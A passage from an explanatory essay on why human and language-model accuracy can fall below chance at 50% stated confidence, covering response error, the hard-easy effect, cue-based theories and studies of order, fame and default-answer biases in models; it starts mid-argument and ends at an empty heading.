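Response error can even hide a real dip. Suppose the sixty answers that the respondent privately rates as coin flips are right only 41% of the time, while the other forty are as accurate as before. The whole bin is then right 49.6% of the time, so the dip almost disappears. This could happen with a language model's stated confidence, because models usually choose their words partly at random and may answer "50%" on one run and "60%" on the next. Averaging the stated confidence over several runs would remove some of that noise.

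The proof doesn't cover answers that respondents mark 50% only because the scale goes no lower, but random error plays no part in those.

### Error before the choice

Response error comes after the choice, but noise could also affect the choice itself. A student might briefly confuse two German cities and wrongly pick the smaller one. A critic could therefore object that the proof leaves out errors made during the choice.

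Let a be the share of questions on which the respondent's evidence favours the right answer, and suppose that noise flips the choice on a share f of questions, regardless of which answer is right. Then

accuracy − 1/2 = (1 − 2f)(a − 1/2)

If the evidence favours the right answer on 60% of the questions and noise flips a quarter of the choices, accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. If noise flips half of them, the respondent is guessing and accuracy is 50%. Random noise can't push accuracy any lower, because flipping more than half of the choices would mean systematically answering against the evidence.

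Accuracy is below one half only if the evidence favours the wrong answer more often than the right one. Even then, noise moves accuracy closer to one half. If the evidence favours the right answer on 35% of the questions, randomly flipping a quarter of the choices raises accuracy to 42.5%.

Language models often have this kind of noise built in, because they may sample an answer at random according to their token probabilities instead of always giving the more likely one. Suppose a calibrated model gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance, and samples its answer from those probabilities. It answers A 60% of the time and is right in 60% of those cases, and answers B 40% of the time and is right in 40% of those. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, or 52%, which is below the 60% it would get by always choosing A but still above 50%.

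Recording the B answers at 40% and then putting them in the 50% bin could lower that bin's accuracy to below one half, but that would be a scoring error.

People may also fail to notice the noise in their own judgment. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* describes an experiment in which participants judged visual displays and rated their confidence, with scoring that rewarded honest ratings. When the displays were more variable, which makes the information harder to combine, participants overestimated how often they were right. Ignoring noise makes people too confident, so they may report 70% confidence in answers that are right 55% of the time, but it doesn't make their answers worse than guesses.

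### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and researchers have also looked for it in language models. Much of the effect comes from the way researchers measure it, so it may not explain the dip, even though questions that get 50% confidence are presumably hard.

One cause is that the confidence scale stops at 50% and 100%. When accuracy on a set of questions is 50%, any error in the reports raises average confidence above accuracy, so the respondent looks overconfident. When every answer is right, any error lowers average confidence below accuracy and looks like underconfidence.

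Another cause is that researchers use the same accuracy figure twice, to decide how hard a set of questions is and to calculate overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Juslin and colleagues illustrate this with invented data. Suppose four sets are equally hard, and a perfectly calibrated respondent reports 75% confidence on each. The respondent should get 75% right on every set, but by luck gets 80% on two and 70% on the other two. The 70% sets then look hard and show five points of overconfidence, while the 80% sets look easy and show five points of underconfidence.

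Juslin and colleagues tried to remove both causes from 17 of their own data sets. In the original data, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every ten-point fall in accuracy. Correcting for the ends of the scale reduced this rise to 4.1 points. To correct for the double use of accuracy, they split each data set in two and measured difficulty on one part and overconfidence on the other. This correction alone reduced the rise to 4.2 points. With both corrections, the rise was 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. They warn that errors can accumulate when corrections are combined, but each correction alone removed about a third of the effect.

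The rest may be regression, the tendency of extreme scores on one measure to go with less extreme scores on a related one. A respondent doesn't know exactly how hard each question is, so confidence varies less than difficulty. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* describes a model observer that makes the best use of noisy visual evidence but doesn't know how clear the signal is on a given trial. Its confidence averages over the possible levels of clarity, so it is too high on the hardest trials and too low on the easiest. *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* gives a similar explanation, that the experimenter sorts the trials by something the observer can't see. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle worked out the mathematical conditions for the effect and concluded that judges of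 all types show it in almost all realistic situations. Finding the effect therefore reveals little about how a particular judge thinks.

The hard-easy effect doesn't require accuracy to fall below chance at 50% confidence, because it concerns averages over a whole test. Suppose a respondent can only guess on a test of 100 questions but, because of response error, reports 50% confidence on 40 questions, 60% on 30 and 70% on 30. Average confidence is 59% and expected accuracy is 50%, so the respondent is overconfident by nine points on a very hard test. But the answers in the 50% bin are guesses like all the others, so half of them should be right.

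### What random error leaves unexplained

Random error probably doesn't account for all human overconfidence. Harvey (1997) objected that supporters of the random-error account use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. In *Option fixation*, Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) tested the rival idea that people settle on the more familiar option and neglect the other one. They gave 184 students a two-choice quiz on personal finance. Students who rated each option separately, as if it were the only one, were less overconfident than students who rated them together, with no significant difference in accuracy. A random-error model could fit this result only by assuming that the procedure changed the amount of error, and Sieck and colleagues complain that such models give little guidance on when to expect such a change. The result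 doesn't weaken the proof, though, because neglecting an option raised confidence without significantly lowering accuracy.

Human accuracy can fall below one half. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, asked 200 Americans questions about which of two large US cities has more people, and afterwards classed a question as hard if fewer than 75% of the answers to it were right. On the hard questions, average confidence was 75.1% but only 45.2% of the answers were right. Random error would have to explain this below-chance score, although it covers answers at all confidence levels, not just those rated 50%.

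Dorst simulated a judge whose confidence is right on average but noisy, on questions where each answer has at least a 50% chance of being right. Only 183 of the 8 million simulated tests had an accuracy of 51.5% or less, so noise almost never brought the score close to the real 45.2%. Such low scores became much easier to produce when Dorst let the quality of the evidence vary from test to test, so that on some tests it was less reliable than it seemed. Dorst thought of applying this second model only after seeing the results, so the good fit is weak evidence for it.

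Dorst's way of sorting the questions also matters. Accuracy will be low on any set of questions chosen because people tended to get them wrong, however sensible those people were. The same holds for a 50% bin. If its accuracy is further below one half than chance can explain, the evidence must have favored the wrong answers, unless someone selected the questions based on how they were answered or the scoring is wrong.

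## How can a cue that usually works make answers worse than guessing?

A cue can be right 91% of the time across all German cities and still be wrong on most questions in a test made up largely of exceptions. A respondent who follows the cue on that test will score below chance. The respondent's 50% confidence in those answers is harder to explain, because someone who follows a good cue should feel fairly sure.

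### From a cue to an answer and a number

Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory of probabilistic mental models describes how a person quickly answers a two-choice question and judges how confident to be in the answer.

The person first tries to recall the answer or deduce it. Someone who remembers that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 can say with 100% confidence that Bonn is larger. Someone who knows that Polish cars carry the letters PL can work out by elimination that a car with a P comes from Portugal. Memory is fallible, so some answers given with certainty are wrong.

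If recall fails, the person thinks of a larger group that contains both options, such as all German cities, known in the theory as the reference class. Facts that tend to go with a large population within that group serve as cues. A city may be a state capital, lie in the industrial Ruhr area, have a short licence-plate code, or have a football team in the Bundesliga, the top German league. Having heard of only one of the two cities can also be a cue.

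The person tries the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid. The football-team cue had a validity of 0.91 among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in 1988/89, which means that in 91% of the pairs where only one city had a Bundesliga team, that city was larger.

A cue helps only if the person knows that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. For Heidelberg and Bonn, the football-team cue doesn't help because neither city had a Bundesliga team. The other cues listed above don't help either, so the person may have to use one that rarely applies, such as whether a city is the national capital, as Bonn then was in West Germany.

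The person stops searching at the first cue that separates the two options, chooses the option it favours, and reports the cue's validity as their confidence. An answer based on the football-team cue therefore gets a confidence of about 91%. If no cue separates the options, the person picks one at random and says 50%.

A person who follows these steps will be well calibrated as long as their estimates of cue validity are accurate and the questions are a fair sample of the reference class.

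### Misleading questions

The common mistake of placing New York farther north than Rome probably comes from a climate cue. Cities with colder winters are usually farther north, and New York's winters are colder than Rome's, but Rome is about one degree of latitude farther north. The same cue gives the right answer for Berlin and Rome, a pair that Gigerenzer and colleagues say is unlikely to appear in a general-knowledge test.

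In the 1980s, the psychologist May studied another misleading question: "Which city has more inhabitants, Hyderabad or Islamabad?" Most people chose Islamabad, although Hyderabad is much larger. May suggested that they relied on Islamabad being a capital. If 80% of capitals are large, they would be 80% confident in Islamabad.

Gigerenzer and colleagues objected that this reasoning ignores Hyderabad, which might be large as well. Let c be the share of capitals that are large and d the share of large cities among those whose status the person doesn't know. If both cities are large, or neither is, assume that the capital has an even chance of being the larger one. Then

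chance that the capital is larger = (1 + c − d) / 2

With c = 0.8 and d = 0.4, this is 70%, not 80%. If 70% of the other cities were large (d = 0.7), it would be 55%. So a fact that sounds like strong evidence for one option may barely distinguish it from the other.

Misleading questions can push accuracy close to zero. When Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked in 1977 whether three-quarters of the world's cacao came from Africa or South America, only 4.8% of the answers were right.

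### Why strong cues alone do not explain the dip

The theory doesn't directly predict the dip. A respondent with no usable cue guesses, says 50% and is right half the time, but one who follows a strong, misleading cue is wrong with high confidence. A test full of questions with misleading cues would therefore lower the high-confidence end of the calibration curve and leave the 50% bin at one half.

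For accuracy to fall below chance on these questions, something must steer the model towards the wrong answer while leaving its reported confidence near 50%. A weak cue could do this, and so could strong cues that conflict.

### Weak cues

Suppose the best cue a respondent can find has a validity of 55%. The respondent will follow it whenever it applies, because they have nothing better to go on. But the cue raises their confidence only five points from 50%, and a respondent who prefers round numbers may still say 50%.

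Now suppose that the cue gives the right answer on only 35 of the 100 questions in a test. If the respondent always follows it and states 50% confidence each time, accuracy in the 50% bin is 35%, or 15 points below chance, even though the stated confidence was only five points below the cue's validity in the wider population. If 40% of the answers in the bin were real guesses, its accuracy would still be 41%.

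A weak cue becomes harmful much more easily than a strong one. The football-team cue would have to lose more than 41 percentage points of validity before following it was worse than guessing, but the weak cue only has to lose more than five. A weak cue can also do worse than guessing by luck. On 34 questions drawn at random, a cue with 55% validity is right on fewer than half about 22% of the time, while a cue with 91% validity almost never is. Luck is unlikely to explain a shortfall as large as the one in the example, because on 60 random questions a cue with 55% validity would be right on 35% or fewer less than once in 500 tries. A result that low suggests that the questions differ from those on which the cue usually works.

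On ordinary questions, a weak cue instead raises accuracy in the 50% bin to about 55%. This fits the Konstanz students' result about as well as response error does.

The size of the dip also depends on how a language model's answer is selected. Suppose the model gives the cue's answer a probability of 55% and the researcher always takes the more probable answer. On the test where the cue is right 35% of the time, the model's accuracy is 35%. If the answer is instead sampled from those probabilities, accuracy is 0.55 × 0.35 + 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.485, or 48.5%. The same model could therefore show a large dip in one study and almost none in another that uses the same questions.

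In the theory, people report a cue's validity as their confidence. The weak-cue account also has to assume that they round a validity slightly above 50% down to 50%. The Konstanz students had a separate category for 51–60%, so a cue with 55% validity should have led them to use it. Without rounding, the account can explain low accuracy in a bin that runs from 50% to 60%, but not among answers rated at exactly 50%.

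### Conflicting cues

Low confidence can also come from good cues that disagree. Suppose a cue with 80% validity favours option A and another with 75% validity favours option B. If the cues err independently, the first gives odds of 4 to 1 for A and the second gives 3 to 1 for B. The combined odds are 4 to 3 for A, or 57%, so the respondent chooses A with little confidence. If most questions on a test are conflicts of this kind in which B is right, accuracy will be low in the lowest-confidence bin.

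In the theory of probabilistic mental models, such conflicts don't normally arise, because the person stops at the first usable cue. Gigerenzer and colleagues make an exception when an experimenter asks for a reason against the chosen answer. The person then keeps searching, and a second cue that favours the other option lowers their confidence, but not below 50%, because the second cue is less valid than the first.

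Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, makes agreement and conflict the basis of all confidence. In this model, a question brings to mind a small sample of considerations, which may be facts, associations or images. They come from a larger pool that people with similar experience share. Each consideration favours one of the two options, and all have equal weight. The majority decides the choice, and confidence rises with the agreement among them. Koriat measures agreement as

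agreement = 1 − √(pq)

where p is the share of considerations that favour the chosen option and q is the share that favour the other. The result runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for full agreement.

Koriat tentatively assumes a sample of about seven considerations. For a hypothetical misleading question where 70% of the pool favours the wrong answer, the table shows how often each split occurs and how often the resulting answer is right, calculated from the binomial distribution. The last column gives the accuracy for an ordinary question, where 70% of the pool favours the right answer.

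| Split among seven considerations | Agreement | Share of answers | Right on misleading question | Right on ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 0.51 | 32% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 to 2 | 0.55 | 34% | 7% | 93% |
| 6 to 1 | 0.65 | 25% | 1% | 99% |
| 7 to 0 | 1.00 | 8% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

If respondents reported the agreement figure as their confidence, the 4-to-3 answers would fall in the 50% bin, and on misleading questions only 30% of those answers would be right. Koriat's model requires only that confidence rise with agreement, not that the two be equal.

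A whole test shows the dip only if misleading questions are common. Splits of 4 to 3 occur equally often on the two kinds of question in the table, so accuracy in that bin falls below one half only if more than half the questions are misleading. If one question in ten is misleading, 66% of the 4-to-3 answers are right. For that figure to fall to 41%, almost three-quarters would have to be misleading. Questions with an evenly divided pool make a deep dip even less likely. They produce a 4-to-3 split 55% of the time, so they supply a large share of the least confident answers, and half of those are right.

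### Questions that most people get wrong

Koriat's interest in the subject began with a study of foreign words, published in 1975. Participants saw pairs of opposites from languages they didn't know, such as "tuun" and "luk", and matched them with English words such as "deep" and "shallow". They got 58.1% right. Even the matches they rated as totally wild guesses were right 54% of the time, slightly better than chance, compared with 66% for those they rated most highly.

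People seemed able to tell when they had guessed well in languages they had never heard of. Koriat suspected that their confidence depended on whatever made an answer attractive to most people, and that it seemed to track accuracy only because the popular answer was usually right. Testing this required questions on which the popular answer was wrong.

Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, gave 41 students 105 two-choice general-knowledge questions and deliberately included many deceptive ones, such as whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. A clear majority, at least 28 of the 41 students, chose the right answer on 35 questions and the wrong answer on 13. On the questions that most students got right, average confidence and accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points. On those that most got wrong, average confidence was 69.2%, but only 22.9%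 of the answers were right.

The correlation between confidence and being right was 0.47 on the questions most students got right but −0.24 on those most got wrong, where students tended to be more confident in their wrong answers. Koriat (2011) found that people were more confident in the popular answer in perceptual judgments too.

The students answered all the questions again. Their initial confidence averaged 72.5% for answers they repeated and 56.4% for answers they changed. This fits the idea that low confidence comes from an inner conflict that could be resolved either way, though some of the changed answers may have been plain guesses. When Koriat looked only at answers with initial confidence above 60%, the average was still higher for repeated answers (87.5%) than for changed ones (80.0%).

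*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) used a larger and more balanced set of questions. The 120 students answered general-knowledge and geography questions, compared lines and shapes, and predicted other people's preferences. The analysis covered 62 questions that most students got right and 62 that most got wrong. The last row of the table gives the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means confidence is uninformative.

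| | Mostly right questions | Mostly wrong questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70.0% | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy | 68.6% | 31.0% | 49.8% |
| Chance that the right answer had higher confidence | 0.600 | 0.432 | 0.516 |

The students were just as confident on the questions they mostly got wrong, so they evidently could not tell which questions were misleading.

These averages can be used to roughly estimate accuracy at the lowest confidence. If confidence in right and in wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, and the lowest bin holds about a third of the wrong answers, then about 36% of the answers in that bin would be right on the mostly wrong questions. So people probably score well below chance at low confidence on a set of misleading questions. But their accuracy is even lower at high confidence, as in the table for Koriat's model.

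If accuracy dips below chance only near 50% confidence and is good above that level, weak cues explain the dip better than a set full of questions like Koriat's. Weak cues could mislead on the questions where the respondent has nothing better to use, while strong cues still work on the others.

Koriat sorted the questions using the same students' answers, which exaggerates how misleading the questions are, but most of the effect seems to be real. Koriat had chosen the questions based on how people answered them in earlier experiments. When new students answered the general-knowledge questions, 75% of the questions stayed in the same class, and on the other tasks the old and new classifications generally agreed. Koriat also notes that it is easy to put together two-choice questions that people answer at about chance, but hard to put together a large set that they reliably get wrong.

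### Open questions in the theory

Gigerenzer and colleagues assume that people learn cue validities from experience, by registering more or less automatically how often things occur together. The validities people learn should then match those in the world on average. They call this "a bold assumption". If it is false, a respondent could trust a cue that is wrong more often than right, even on a fair sample of questions.

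A cue's validity also depends on which cases the reference class includes. Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, reports how the validity of twelve cues to the size of German cities changed when the class was limited to cities above four different minimum populations. One cue's validity fell from 77% to 0%. A respondent who learned that cue on the first group of cities and relied on it for the second would get every answer wrong, even if nobody had picked trick questions. For a general-knowledge test that mixes topics, it isn't clear what the reference class is. Koriat points out that each question may bring up different cues, whose validities are hard to define.

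The theory's developers also underestimated how useful ignorance could be. Hoffrage expected German students to do much better on German cities than on American ones, many of which they had never heard of. The students got 75.7% right on the German cities and 76.0% on the American ones, although their average confidence was lower on the American ones (72.3% against 79.5%). A later version of the theory therefore puts recognition first, so a person who recognises only one of the two cities picks that one. In a later experiment, students did so about 80% of the time when they knew nothing about the recognised city beyond its name.

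It is also unsettled whether people stop at one cue. In a 1980 experiment, people were asked for every reason they could think of for and against each option, and they gave about three on average and never more than four. Gigerenzer and colleagues infer from this that few usable cues come to mind, so a quick search would end at the first. Koriat thinks a similar count is too low, because people can't put many of their associations into words. Asking people to write down a reason against their answer reduced overconfidence by only about two points, which was not statistically significant. That result doesn't settle the question, because Gigerenzer and colleagues also expected little change on average, given that a second cue could just as easily support the first as contradict it.

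Koriat's data are some evidence that people weigh several considerations. On the questions that most students got wrong in the 2018 study, students who chose the right answer were less confident than those who chose the popular wrong one (66.6% against 70.8%). We would expect this if they had drawn an unusual and more divided sample from the same pool of considerations. In the one-cue theory, people who rely on the same cue and judge it equally valid choose the same answer with the same confidence. The theory could still explain the difference if the minority had relied on a different, weaker cue.

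## Which cues pull language models to the wrong answer?

Fame, order of mention and word association all sway language models when they compare two things, and order usually has the largest effect. Lehmann and colleagues measured this on questions much like the German city pairs. Small models almost certainly scored below half on some pairs where a cue pointed to the wrong answer. But the study didn't record the models' confidence, so we can't tell whether those errors would fall in a 50% confidence bin.

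### Fame, order and word association

Lehmann and colleagues tested ten models with public weights and 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The models compared pairs of entities on ten numerical attributes, including the population of cities, the length of rivers, the atomic number of elements and the hotness of peppers. The researchers paired each entity with one random partner from the lower half of the range and one from the upper half, which gave a mix of near-ties and easy comparisons. They asked about each pair in six wordings, three for the larger entity and three for the smaller. In separate prompts, they asked the models for the numbers themselves.

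Ranking the pairs by the numbers the models recalled was correct more often than the models' direct answers were. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B recalled numbers more accurately than some much larger models, yet did worse when comparing two entities directly. Many of the errors therefore did not come from missing knowledge.

The researchers examined three cues that might have driven the direct answers: an entity's fame, the word associations of its name, and whether the question mentioned it first. They measured fame by page views, and word association by whether the name is closer in typical usage to words like "longest" or to words like "shortest".

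Fame is a weak but useful cue on most of these topics. The more famous entity was the larger one in 63% of the city pairs, 68% of the country pairs and 61% of the river pairs, but only 50% of the building pairs. The more famous chemical element had the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen and oxygen are the best known. A model that went by fame alone would get about three-quarters of the element pairs wrong. But the models recalled atomic numbers better than any other attribute, so they had little need for a cue there.

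Cues can overlap with each other and with real knowledge. For example, Mount Everest is famous, often appears near the word "tallest", and is the tallest mountain. Lehmann and colleagues therefore sorted the questions into 16 groups, according to whether each of the three cues and the model's own numbers pointed to the right answer. They kept the same number of questions from each group. In this balanced set, each cue is right half the time, so a model that followed only one cue would score 50%.

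Dividing accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one gives a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. For order, the ratio was almost 2 in the worst case, Qwen3-1.7B. For the model's own numbers, it reached about 1.5 in the largest models.

The text of the paper gives these ratios without the accuracies behind them, but the two are linked. If a model's average accuracy on the balanced set is A and the ratio for a cue is R, then

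accuracy when the cue misleads = 2A / (1 + R)

The order ratio for Qwen3-1.7B was about 1.93, inferred from a related reported statistic. The table compares it with a typical ratio for fame.

| Average accuracy | When order misleads (R = 1.93) | When fame misleads (R = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 38% | 50% |
| 60% | 41% | 55% |
| 70% | 48% | 64% |

Qwen3-1.7B would need an average accuracy above 73% to stay above 50% on questions where order pulled it toward the wrong answer. The smallest models were barely better than chance overall, so its accuracy on those questions was almost certainly below 50%. Fame can push accuracy below 50% only if a model is already close to chance, and then only by a few points.

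Larger models relied on cues more selectively. When the 32-billion-parameter models followed their own numbers instead of the cues, the two numbers tended to be far apart, so comparing them is reliable even if both are rough. For the smallest models, the size of the gap made little difference. A model's numbers also varied more across wordings on pairs where it then followed the cues, especially in the largest models. This variation is the study's closest substitute for a measure of confidence. It suggests that large models rely on cues mainly when their knowledge is uncertain, and one would expect those answers to be at the low end of the confidence scale.

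The accuracy of three Qwen3 models rose by 5 to 9 percentage points when they could write up to 1,024 tokens of step-by-step reasoning before answering. All three cues then had a negligible effect on the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, but order still strongly affected the smallest model.

Models often chose an answer before recalling any numbers, so their written reasoning was not always a real comparison. The numbers could also differ between a direct question and the reasoning. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave heights of 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 metres for the Grand Colombier, which is the wrong order. While reasoning, it gave about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis as the lower, though Mount Davis is actually 979 metres high.

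### When a default answer lowers accuracy

Some models tend to give a default answer, such as the first option or "yes", when the evidence is balanced. This habit lowers accuracy below one half only if the other answer is correct on most of those questions.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if someone is probably going to a party, it follows that they might be there, but not that they certainly will be. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, said "yes" to nearly everything. On plainly worded questions, it was right 99.7% of the time when the inference was valid and 3.0% when it was not. Its overall accuracy was 54.8%, because the full test also contained negated questions, which made "no" the right answer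 about as often as "yes".

The same model would score differently on an unbalanced test. If 40% of the plainly worded questions had the answer "yes", it would score 0.4 × 99.7% + 0.6 × 3.0%, or about 42%. If 60% did, it would score about 61%.

Larger models also tend to default to one answer, though less strongly. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% both when the correct answer was "yes" and when it was "no". Claude Opus 4.7 was one of them, but it leaned towards "no", and its accuracy was 25 percentage points lower when the correct answer was "yes". Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and they did not report how confident the models were.

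One of the models' lowest scores probably comes from how their answers were graded. On questions that began "Does it not follow that", the 29 models together were right only 29.2% of the time. The researchers point out that "yes" is ambiguous here because it can mean "yes, it follows". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 78.5% of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid" but only 17.5% of those that used "not correct" or "not valid". If "yes" to the second kind were graded as meaning that the conclusion was correct, its accuracy there would be 82.5%, close to its score on the unambiguous wording.

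In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that five models leaned toward negative answers on tasks about legal texts. In English, replacing a neutral choice between two labels with a yes-or-no question increased negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

When the question was "Do you disagree?", answering "no" meant accepting the statement, and all five models accepted statements less often than under the neutral wording. GPT-4o, for example, accepted 2,129 statements under the neutral wording and 1,476 under the "disagree" wording. These counts fit a bias towards rejecting statements better than Braun's interpretation, which is a bias towards the word "no" regardless of its meaning. Part of the difference may also come from order, because the accepting label always came first in the neutral version.

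How a shift towards "no" affected accuracy depended on the mistakes a model was already making. Mistral-Small-24B had wrongly accepted many statements on one task, so the shift raised its accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B had wrongly accepted only nine statements on another task, so the same shift lowered its accuracy. Braun does not report how confident the models were.

Models also favour certain positions when there are more than two options. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested about 14,000 four-choice questions with the right answer in each position in turn. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy differed by 15.3 points between the best and worst positions. The gap grew to 56.9 points when the prompt included five worked examples, which may themselves favour certain letters, and shrank to 5.1 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead. For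 GPT-5.2, the gap was 3.6 points in English, but 20.8 in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not measure confidence.

Such gaps largely cancel out in a test with a balanced key. The questions in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) had right answers spread roughly evenly over four positions, and a single run gave almost the same accuracy as the average over all positions. But *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that when models write multiple-choice questions, they put the right answer in some positions more than others. Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models mostly favoured B, and almost all models underused D. If one model takes a test that another wrote, the position it defaults to may differ from the one the writer favoured for right answers.

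### How confident are default answers?

Default answers can carry either low or high confidence. The best evidence for low confidence comes from Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*. They used questions about social bias to test models that return a probability for each option instead of writing a reply, as well as some ordinary language models. Swapping the options changed between 0% and 72.6% of a model's choices. They report that a model's confidence tracked how unstable its answers were, not how biased they were.

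This suggests that order tends to determine the answers a model is least sure of, which are the ones that matter for the dip. But many of the questions had no factually right answer, so a changed answer was not necessarily an error.

Models follow other defaults with near-certainty. In one of the same tests, swapping two sentences changed the probability of a judgment from 1.00 to 0.005. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) had models complete a sentence about the colour of a marble drawn at random from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o gave "red" a token probability of 99.7%, when the right figure was about 50%. GPT-4o-mini often chose the first colour mentioned and Llama-3.1-8B the second, whatever the counts. If a default like this leads to wrong answers, and answers are grouped by token probability,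 the errors will be in the top bin, not the 50% bin. These are older models, and they were predicting a random draw, not answering a factual question.

### How order can cause a dip on a balanced test

A balanced key keeps a default from pulling the overall score below one half, but accuracy within a confidence bin can still fall below that. For example, a hypothetical model might have slight evidence for the right option on every question and a somewhat stronger pull towards whichever option comes first. When the right option comes first, the evidence and the pull combine, and the model chooses it with 67% confidence. When the right option comes second, the pull outweighs the evidence, and the model chooses the wrong option with 57% confidence. If a researcher asks every question in both orders, the model is right half the time, but all its wrong answers are in the 50–60% bin and all its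 right answers are in the 60–70% bin.

The split is less extreme if the strength of the evidence varies between questions. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong option, the model is

log-odds = evidence + pull, if the right option comes first

log-odds = evidence − pull, if the right option comes second

If the pull is 0.5 and the evidence is normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the model is right 57% of the time overall but only 38% in the 50–60% confidence bin. Accuracy stays close to one half among answers with almost exactly 50% confidence, so this kind of dip appears only in a bin with some width.

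This result requires the pull to be stronger than the evidence on most questions. If the evidence is stronger, the model usually chooses the right option in both orders, and its less confident answers are mostly right too. The ratios Lehmann and colleagues found make a strong pull plausible for small models, but their study has no confidence data, so it cannot test this. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing an answer would remove the effect, because the model would always choose the option that the evidence favours.

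Any other cue, including fame, could have the same effect if it is stronger than the model's evidence, even on a test where the cue is right half the time. The model is less confident when the cue and the evidence conflict than when they agree, and it is also more often wrong.

### Famous and plausible wrong options

A model may also choose a wrong option because it recognises the name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four-choice questions with different sets of wrong options. In the trap version, all three wrong options were more famous than the right answer.

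In one of their results, average confidence stayed between 54% and 59% however famous the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least famous choices to 3% for the most famous. This resembles an extreme dip, but confidence was well above the 25% that would indicate a guess among four options. The question design also explains much of the drop. In the trap version, the right answer is always the least famous option, so a model that chooses a very famous one is bound to be wrong.

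A fairer test is whether a model's accuracy falls when the same questions get more famous wrong options. The smaller models lost little or no accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 44.9% right with ordinary wrong options and 45.5% with famous ones, perhaps because a world-famous name can be easy to rule out. Larger commercial models did lose accuracy, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. It isn't clear how confident these two models were in their additional errors, because the confidence figures come from token probabilities, which most commercial providers do not release.

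Models usually get more questions right when they choose from a list that includes plausible wrong options than when they answer without options. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) compared the two formats for nine models from the GPT-4 era. On a hard set of factual questions, adding four options turned 1,569 of GPT-4o's failures into right answers and 137 of its right answers into wrong ones. On an easier set, Llama-3.1-8B gained 776 right answers and lost 184. Some of these gains are lucky guesses among the four options. Chhikara asked the models to state their confidence but doesn't report it separately for the answers that became wrong.

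### False hints

A hint can name the wrong answer outright. Chetvergov and colleagues asked 18 models thousands of questions, including where the actor Solomon Mikhoels was assassinated. The right answer is Minsk. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that an alleged expert insisted on Yakutsk, and instructed them to verify this before answering.

Such prompts turned many right answers into wrong ones, but seldom by making the model adopt the suggested answer. Depending on the model, the most harmful wording turned between 9% and 79% of its right answers into wrong ones. Models switched directly to the suggested answer in 0.04% to 27.5% of the cases where such a switch was possible. Llama-3-8B lost 72% of its right answers under pressure from the supposed expert, yet switched to the expert's answer less than 1% of the time. Many of the lost answers became "I don't know", "No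 correct option" or a different wrong answer.

On a two-choice question without these alternatives, a model that abandons the right answer must pick the wrong one. False hints could therefore lower accuracy more on such questions than the switching rates suggest. But Chetvergov and colleagues report confidence only for the prompts without hints, so we can't tell from their data whether hints cause errors at confidence near 50%.

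### Conflicting information

We would expect a model to report low confidence when good evidence points both ways. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested this with 45 invented patients whose memory problems came from either Alzheimer's disease or depression. GPT-4.1-nano chose between the two diagnoses and stated its confidence. Each case appeared in three differently worded prompts.

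The model did worst on cases that pointed moderately to Alzheimer's but also included signs of depression. It got 4 of 9 right (44.4%), with an average confidence of 72.8%. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 70.0%, so it did not rate these cases as coin flips.

Nine trials are also too few to show below-chance accuracy. A fair coin gives four or fewer heads in nine tosses exactly half the time. Even a model with a 72.8% chance of getting each answer right would get four or fewer right about 7% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the nine trials came from only three patients.

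The errors fit a default towards depression. The model also leaned that way in cases Nazzal designed to be undecidable, with average confidence between 64% and 71%. It got all nine of the matching cases of moderate depression with conflicting signs right. Pooling these with the Alzheimer's cases gives 13 right out of 18 (72%) at an average confidence of 74%, which is close to perfect calibration. The default looks harmful only when the Alzheimer's cases are scored on their own. A newer model, GPT-5.5, made no errors on the 108 trials with a right answer.

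### The Inverse Scaling Prize

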